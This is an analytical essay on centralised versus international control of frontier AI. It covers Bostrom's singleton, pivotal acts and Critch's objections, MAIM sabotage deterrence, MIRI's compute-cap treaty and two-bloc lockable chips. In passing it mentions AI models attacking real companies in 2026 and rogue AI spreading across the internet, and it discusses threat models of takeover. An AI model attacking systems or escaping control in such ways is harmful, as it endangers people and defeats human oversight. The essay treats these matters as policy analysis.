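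A single AI project that could stop all others would come close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Its great advantage is that it could solve problems that separate states fail to solve, such as arms races.

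Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but he has serious reservations. When one country is badly governed, its people can leave or copy a neighbour, and other countries may overtake it. A bad singleton would have no neighbours or rivals, and surveillance technology might let it last forever. He adds that trying to create one by force would be especially risky while other powers could still fight back, although trying to prevent one could also be dangerous.

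A group with a decisive strategic advantage could stop all other AI programmes by threat or attack. Amadori and colleagues define such an advantage as enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. People who expect a group to gain one usually think that recursive self-improvement would widen a small lead until nobody could catch up.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more general reason for strong central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls (useful inventions) and grey ones (mixed blessings), but never a black one (an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it). In his example, anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning research would only delay the discovery, and once it was made, a few people among billions could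 destroy city after city.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- There is no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
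- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He sees little scope for changing people's motives, so his general remedies are far stronger preventive policing and global governance. The world would need constant surveillance of everyone to be ready for any black ball, including one as easy to use as his imagined bomb.

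Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that his argument doesn't settle whether more surveillance or a world government would be desirable overall. Narrower measures can deal with some dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own DNA-making machines.

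AI falls somewhere between the real atomic bomb and Bostrom's imaginary one in how hard it is to control. A few inspectors could find most of the data centres that train frontier models, but controlling the use of open-weight models would require much more intrusive policing.

### A single government project

A government could stop its domestic competitors by law, without superintelligence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a project might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and direct the supply of essential materials and services. If the project took most of the computing power, no other American developer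 could train a frontier model, even though the companies would stay in private hands. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. She proposes seven safeguards in case it happens:

- Technical staff report dangerous abilities at fixed intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a listed ability appears. They also get an emergency channel and legal protection for dissent.
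- Both staff and leaders can trigger a pause, and development continues only after the team has made a positive case that the next stage is safe.
- A board of technical experts, with authority granted by Congress, can veto decisions such as training a new model.
- Auditors check how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows foreign AI programmes and plans for crises, including theft of the model and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
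- Another team develops ways to check compliance with an international agreement.
- The board limits how much research the project may hand over to AI.

The emergency channel has a useful precedent in CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. Within a year, it had cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. But fast warnings help only if leaders are willing to stop, so the board's veto is the most important item on the list. Even the veto would protect Americans better than anyone else, since the geopolitics division would study foreign governments without answering to them.

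A US project also wouldn't stop China, which has enough computing power to train its own large models. So the project would eventually have to negotiate with China or overpower it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a non-violent plan for using a decisive advantage, one that leaves adversaries their sovereignty and doesn't provoke retaliation. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and accepts that it may be impossible. If it is, she would have the project turn to diplomacy.

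### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. He denies that the first team to build AGI should therefore attack the other projects. Most of his objections concern the years before the team could attack, because he thinks the plan would start doing harm as soon as people knew about it.

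Other companies would fear sabotage of their computers, and their staff might fear for their physical safety. These companies would hurry to finish first and take more risks. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the plan raises enmity, which makes a close race more dangerous. Other institutions would also become reluctant to work with the team, including on safety.

The plan would also harm the team carrying it out. The team would have to recruit people willing to destroy other people's property for the greater good, and such people might also turn on their colleagues. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch imagines a chief executive who wonders whether an employee will leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. As the team grew, its members would trust each other less. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before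 competitors could defend themselves, just when a mistake about its safety would matter most.

Critch thinks humanity should have weapons that can disable computers in an emergency, such as an AI spreading across the internet, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones who plan to build them. He also thinks a developer would have AI systems with surprising abilities well before it had AGI. If it demonstrated these to influential outsiders, they could help regulate the technology.

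Commenters on Critch's essay replied that supporters of a pivotal act know it will probably fail but think regulation is even less likely to work. On this view, Critch would have to show that the alternatives offer a better chance of survival, not just list the drawbacks of a pivotal act. Supporters can also point out that even after the Covid pandemic, governments hadn't agreed on a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the danger is easy to understand and there is much less money to be made than in AI.

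Supporters are right that the comparison is what matters, but it has to include Critch's objections, because a plan that makes rivals hurry and drives away careful staff is less likely to produce a safe AI. It also has to include what happens after the act, when the group would need to hold off every government on earth. An AI that could do that safely might not be much easier to build than one people could trust with anything.

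Critch proposes instead a "pivotal process", in which many institutions share the work. He imagines states and companies separately making the internet more secure and installing devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. No single actor would change the whole world at once. He considers this safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory, but doesn't claim it will succeed.

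Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* by asking who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. His criticism of the example is fair, since a network that can disable any computer has to watch them all, and a false alarm could destroy a hospital's computers. It is less convincing against the general idea, because if several states had to agree before anyone used the devices, none of them could use the network alone to rule the others.

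### Why rivals might strike first

A government project would face the same fear on a larger scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A promise that the AI is safe therefore does little to reassure other countries, since a superintelligence that obeys its owner gives that owner a decisive advantage.

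They expect states to respond with sabotage, and list the steps roughly in order of severity:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, much as the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iran's nuclear programme.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power stations.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

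Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a data centre would do little to protect it. They estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build and could bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and treacherous staff. The result is a standoff in which each state holds back from trying to dominate because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it is already the default. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes.

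The idea is attractive because it could delay superintelligence without requiring the United States and China to trust each other. However, the threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see the danger and respond in time. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* doesn't discuss sabotage, but it argues that a company or state becomes unstoppable if it grows faster than others can recognise the danger, work together and act. Napoleon and Nazi Germany gained ground quickly at first, but lost once their expansion slowed and their enemies had time to combine.

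AI may not slow down in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing their own research could fit a decade of progress into a year. A rival that took three months to notice and respond would then face two and a half years' worth of progress. Governments that know this might attack early and on thin evidence, because outsiders can't easily tell training from ordinary use. Under MAIM, a state can also expect an attack if any rival thinks the state's project is too risky, so the most nervous government would in effect set the limit for everyone.

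Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer that doesn't realise it has been attacked may just try again. An attack that corrupts a model's weights could also damage its safety training.

MAIM is still a strong objection to a single national project, even if it isn't a reliable way to keep the peace. Supporters of such a project have to explain how it would survive the years before it gained a decisive advantage, when rivals would fear it but it could not yet defend itself.

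### When control is the catastrophe

Even a successful project might do irreversible harm. Whoever controlled access to the world's AI chips would have power over a resource that armies and economies increasingly depend on. A ruler who seized that power and replaced soldiers and officials with AI might be impossible to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues fear "an unshakable totalitarian regime" if one state gains a monopoly. Some people would consider such a future worse than extinction, because it could involve vast suffering with no prospect of an end.

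AI chips would be harder to control without tyranny than uranium, which supporters of tight control often cite as a precedent. Inspectors can monitor the uranium in a power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work, and nobody knows of a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy.

Rules for the largest data centres needn't be oppressive, since most people will never own 50,000 chips. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement halved every year, a model that takes 50,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in five years and 50 in ten. A government determined to stop every such project would have to inspect owners of fewer and fewer chips. Yudkowsky's second premise, that more and more groups will be able to build dangerous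 AI, is therefore also a reason to expect the control to become oppressive.

A simple comparison shows what supporters have to establish. Let a be the amount by which control reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, t the amount by which it raises the chance of a permanent tyranny, and b how bad that tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Leaving other costs aside, control is worthwhile only if

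a > t × b

Suppose that control cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 10% but adds 15 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Control is worthwhile if tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, because 0.10 is more than 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, but it does more harm than good if tyranny would be equally bad. Nobody can measure these numbers, but anyone who argues for control without counting the added risk of tyranny is treating that risk as zero.

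Mistakes would also be much harder to correct than in the other cases. Lutnick could withdraw the June order, but a group that destroyed its rivals' hardware because of a false alarm couldn't undo the damage. If it had a decisive advantage, no court or legislature could hold it accountable.

### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that persuasion won't stop everyone. Critch accepts that AGI is dangerous and that other projects would build it, but he rejects the pivotal act because he thinks outsiders can be persuaded to help. If he is right, one group would not need to overpower the rest, even if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky says.

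A halt may also require persuading fewer people than the premise suggests. Because chipmaking depends heavily on ASML and TSMC, a handful of governments could cut off most of the supply of new chips with ordinary laws, without superintelligence. China's own chip industry and the stock of existing chips would remain, so a lasting halt would need China's agreement, but only a few states would have to negotiate it. A halt would be much harder to achieve if algorithms improved until a few hundred chips were enough to build superintelligence.

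The events of 2026 partly support each side. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic and the US-China hotline all followed attacks by AI models on real companies. Critch had predicted roughly this reaction to frightening demonstrations. But the pauses lasted weeks, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to expect more refusals: armed forces want many of the abilities that a moratorium would forbid.

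Better evidence would come from a government that gave up something it wanted. The third premise would look much weaker if the United States and China let inspectors into their largest data centres, or if either halted a military AI programme after a warning. If an AI caused a disaster that killed thousands of people and the major powers still refused any binding limit, the premise would look much stronger. Even then, supporters of a single project would have to show that its AI was safe and that its owners could be trusted with it.

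## International control of compute, from the Baruch Plan to current proposals

Governments could also stop dangerous AI projects by treaty, so that no single project has to overpower the rest. They tried to control the atomic bomb this way in 1946, with the Baruch Plan, and failed. The more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 largely worked. Current proposals for AI borrow from both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, is the most detailed. It proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China.

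### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal for international control to a new United Nations commission. Under the proposal, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb, license and inspect the rest, and help countries use atomic energy for peaceful purposes.

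In return the United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its knowledge of how to make them. It would do this only after other countries had accepted the treaty and opened themselves to inspection, and the authority was working. Baruch argued that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon.

Baruch also wanted swift and certain punishment for violators. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and he wanted no veto over punishment under this treaty. The rule would have applied to the United States too, but America had little to fear because it and its friends had a comfortable majority in the UN at the time. The Soviet Union would have lost its main protection against a verdict it thought unfair.

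Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would work out the checks later, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union was building a bomb at the time, and the United States would have had to disarm with no good way of knowing whether it was.

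The commission backed the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the United States offered, but American conduct didn't help. During the talks, the United States exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll, and Congress passed a law that stopped the country from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the first bombs.

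The main problem with the Baruch Plan was that the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, asked other countries to accept inspection before it gave anything up. Inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines and laboratories were, and the United States could then have found reasons to keep its bombs. Aschenbrenner's plan for AI, in which the United States offers China a deal once America has clearly won, follows the same order, and China would probably be suspicious for the same reason. But the United States has no monopoly on advanced AI today, so both countries have something to give up and could do so at the same time.

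### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith, though the five did not have to disarm first or by any set date.

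The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked well by the standards of arms control. It has 191 parties, and only four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined and then left.

Critics complain that the Non-Proliferation Treaty made inequality permanent. More than half a century after it took effect, all five recognized nuclear states still have their weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which took away the non-nuclear states' best chance to press for disarmament. Indian officials have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. A country that accepted it in 1970 could at least believe the inequality was temporary.

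### What MIRI's draft would ban

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had also drawn on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Scher and colleagues go much further into the details. They limit training by the number of operations it uses:

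| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, on site |
| Over 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Over 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train in 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The American framework of 2025 and China's draft export rules both start at 10^26, a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a cautious number. People could keep using existing models.

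Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they perform

16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

At that rate, a small company with unmonitored chips could break the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to break the upper limit of 10^24.

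Countries would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters, register them and bring them under monitoring. Big data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them over a network. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making chips.

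The limit of 16 chips is far below the number inspectors could reliably find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to detect and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Their plan relies on spies, sales records and whistleblowers to catch such projects, and would give whistleblowers and their families asylum.

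Inspectors at the registered sites would need to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster links between chips than running models does, so slower cables could make training impractical. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of operators' declared work. If they still couldn't tell whether chips were being used for training, those chips would have to stay off. Monitoring devices inside the chips could eventually replace many of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop.

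The treaty would also ban some research, which the proposal acknowledges is "normally a bad idea". Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and could be trained without approval. The ban would therefore cover work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, among other things. Officials would interview researchers and follow their careers. Such monitoring is feasible for the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top companies, but much less so for the millions of people with some technical knowledge of AI.

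### Who would run it, and what happens to states that refuse

A council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first and possibly only members. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Other countries could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore them.

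Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could apparently each block inspections on their own territory. Baruch had tried to remove the great powers' veto over punishment, and MIRI's draft gives it back to two of them. This makes the treaty easier for them to sign, but each would have to rely on its own spies to detect the other's violations.

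Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Even ordinary chips of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, such as those in phones and laptops, would need authorisation. A non-member could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues say members could also stop this.

If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, treaty members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a single member could sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and end once the danger had passed. The attacker couldn't annex territory, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The treaty would formalise much of the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect even without one.

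A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable all its larger clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack afterwards. These terms also apply to the United States and China, although it is hard to see who could enforce them against the United States. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that the two countries could install kill switches in each other's clusters.

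The draft deals fairly well with the problem that sank the Baruch Plan as far as the two leading powers are concerned, because both would register their chips and stop large training runs on the same schedule. The United States would still give up more, since it is ahead. Scher and colleagues accept this, and they concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and tightening the rules as trust grows.

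### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants to make frontier AI safer without stopping it. Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, describes four institutions that could develop over years or decades:

1. National regulators would require risk assessments before the largest training runs, currently those above 10^26 operations. They would later audit data centres and could block unsafe releases.
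2. An International AI Agency would agree common standards, check that countries followed them and help to share the benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
4. The United States and its allies would run a joint project with companies to train the most advanced models.

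The Secure Chips Agreement provides most of the pressure. It needs only a few members because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain. A country that failed the standards could comply later and start buying chips. This is better for outsiders than a permanent ban, and it reverses part of the Baruch Plan's order, since the supplier delivers chips soon after the buyer accepts inspection.

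But the suppliers would judge who qualified, at least until the agency was well established. Belfield expects the agency to start without China, because of the chip controls and fears of spying. He acknowledges that the agreement could draw the same complaint as the NPT, that it divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He thinks Saudi Arabia and the UAE in particular might resent it.

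The joint project would be less equal still. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay a share and the United States keeps control. The chips would be in America, and Washington would make the main decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. He ranks this project above both a private and a purely national one on legitimacy, safety and the risk of war, but last on feasibility. It would do more to reassure Japan than China. Belfield's best argument for it is that having many partners would make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret.

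### Chips that either side can lock

Technology might replace some of the trust that these treaties need. *Part III* of a study for ARIA, a British research agency, examines a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). This extra processor, sealed in with an AI chip, can enforce rules about what the chip may do and prove to a rival what it has done, so the rival doesn't have to rely on the owner's word.

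Whoever designs the processor might hide a backdoor in it. One solution is to use two processors, one from each rival bloc, built to the same specifications. All work passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs don't match. A pair of nested cases, also from different blocs, could protect the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the cost of security from, say, 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

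This gives each bloc a near-veto over the other's compute, because the chip stops if either processor fails to agree. That power makes the arrangement attractive but also dangerous. If the American processor had a hidden flaw that made it disagree on command, Washington could shut down Chinese data centres in a crisis, and China could do the same to American ones through a flaw in its own processor. Both blocs would have to inspect the factories and test the finished devices.

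Suppose that inspectors take apart one device in every thousand, and someone has tampered with a thousand of them. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

With only a hundred bad devices, the chance of detection falls to about 10%. Random tests would help prevent the secret training of a large model, because that would take many bad devices. They would do much less to prevent theft, because a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

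Countries in neither bloc could trust the design as long as the two blocs didn't collude against them. The design would reassure India about spying by the United States or China, but not about a joint decision by the two governments to keep India's chips locked.

| Proposal | Who holds the chips | Who could switch them off | Who votes | What happens to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Their present owners, mostly at monitored sites | The council; possibly the United States and China separately | The United States and China, each with a veto | No AI chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |
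| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Companies in approved countries | Supplier states, if they require remote controls in chips | Not settled, but supplier states have most of the leverage | No large purchases of the newest chips until they comply |
| Allied project (Belfield) | The project, at sites in the United States | Mainly the US government | The United States decides after consulting allies | Rivals are outside, with a possible agreement later |
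| Two-bloc hardware (Aarne and Petrie) | Owners in each bloc | Either bloc, through its own processor | A separate agreement would have to settle this | They must trust the two blocs not to collude |

### How far chips resemble uranium

The comparison with nuclear material works best for the supply chain. Belfield compares a training run to uranium enrichment because both use scarce equipment at a large site to turn a fairly harmless input into something powerful. Chips are easier to control in one way, since many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the specialised goods that nuclear suppliers restrict have between 6 and 59 each. Denying access to chips also takes effect faster, because chips become outdated within a few years while warheads last for decades.

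Inspecting private companies' data centres would also have precedents in the nuclear industry, though the companies might dislike it. The IAEA watches over 700 nuclear sites with some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

The comparison is much weaker for what the process produces. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. Inspectors can also tell power station fuel from bomb material by its level of enrichment, but no comparable test separates safe uses of an AI chip from dangerous ones.

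The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't change. The IAEA assumes it is about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If that amount fell by two thirds a year, as the computing needed for a given AI ability does, inspectors would be looking for about 300 grams after four years. A treaty on chips would need regular revision just to remain as effective, which is why MIRI's draft also limits research.

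Finally, the NPT can survive a few failures. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the world has so far avoided nuclear war. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so for them an AI treaty with as many failures as the NPT would be a disaster. People who mainly fear criminal misuse of AI or an arms race can accept some failures, so the nuclear record is more encouraging for them.

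### What governments had agreed by late 2026

No government had agreed to anything like these proposals by November 2026. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two official statements are nearly identical and describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but the American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

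In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This could be useful groundwork, because governments that can't agree on how to test a model are unlikely to agree on which models to ban.

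Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency was vaguer, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

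Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be broader if it held. But an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine suggests.

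None of this limits either country's compute or lets anyone inspect a data centre. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" on the same trip. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has many more members, but it hasn't limited anyone's compute either.

Some people outside government want much more. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Amodei has also called for slowing down, but he asks less of governments, since he wants coordination with China only as far as each side can check on the other. The hotline is still worth having because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident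 for an attack, and it requires little trust between them.

### Two votes for the whole world

If superintelligence threatens everyone, a treaty between the United States and China would protect Kenyans and Brazilians too, and they might reasonably prefer it to a race in which they also have no vote. But the two powers would decide for everyone how serious the danger was and how much computing was too much. Under MIRI's draft, members would have to assume that anyone who trained a model above the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. A Brazilian university that trained a weather model this way would have to prove that it wasn't. The draft also says that "credible evidence" of a forbidden project can justify an attack.

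The treaty would probably reduce the danger from large training runs, because few countries could replace the chips they lost. It would do less about small hidden clusters. It would do least about a secret project in the United States or China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, because either could block inspections on its own territory. Other countries would have to hope that American and Chinese intelligence agencies were monitoring each other closely.

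The type of danger determines whether milder controls would be enough. Belfield's licensing system would let most countries train large models under supervision, and it deals reasonably well with theft and careless developers. Scher and colleagues reply that no inspector knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so supervised training could still kill everyone. If they are right, they have a strong argument that their stricter limits are necessary. But those limits would deprive the world of decades of medical and economic benefits, and would provide much less protection than they expect if alignment turns out to be easier.

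The treaty's limits are the same for every member, which is more even-handed than US export controls, but members would start from unequal positions. American and Chinese companies could keep running frontier models trained with far more than 10^24 operations, while a country without such a model could never train one. This would repeat the NPT's division between countries that had the bomb by 1967 and those that didn't. Open-weight models would soften the division, since anyone may already hold a copy, but they wouldn't give other countries the strongest closed models. The treaty also allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites, and the United States and China would probably claim most of those exceptions.

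The treaty's provision for review is its weakest point for outsiders. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of success in alignment research and wide agreement that the methods work, but the council would judge whether those conditions had been met. Either power could veto any relaxation if it found the arrangement convenient. A smaller country that tired of waiting could leave only by handing over its chips.

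Some of this would be fairly easy to improve. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's board of governors, but that board has 35 members, while theirs would start with two and allow for more. Elected seats for other regions, and a rule that no country may vote on an inspection of its own territory, would make the treaty fairer and harder to cheat. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority change the rules that chips enforce, with a basic set of rules as a fallback. The United States and China might refuse to sign on such terms, as the Soviet Union refused Baruch's. Guaranteed access to computing for countries that comply would be an easier concession, because the two powers would keep their voting power even if they had to give up some chips.
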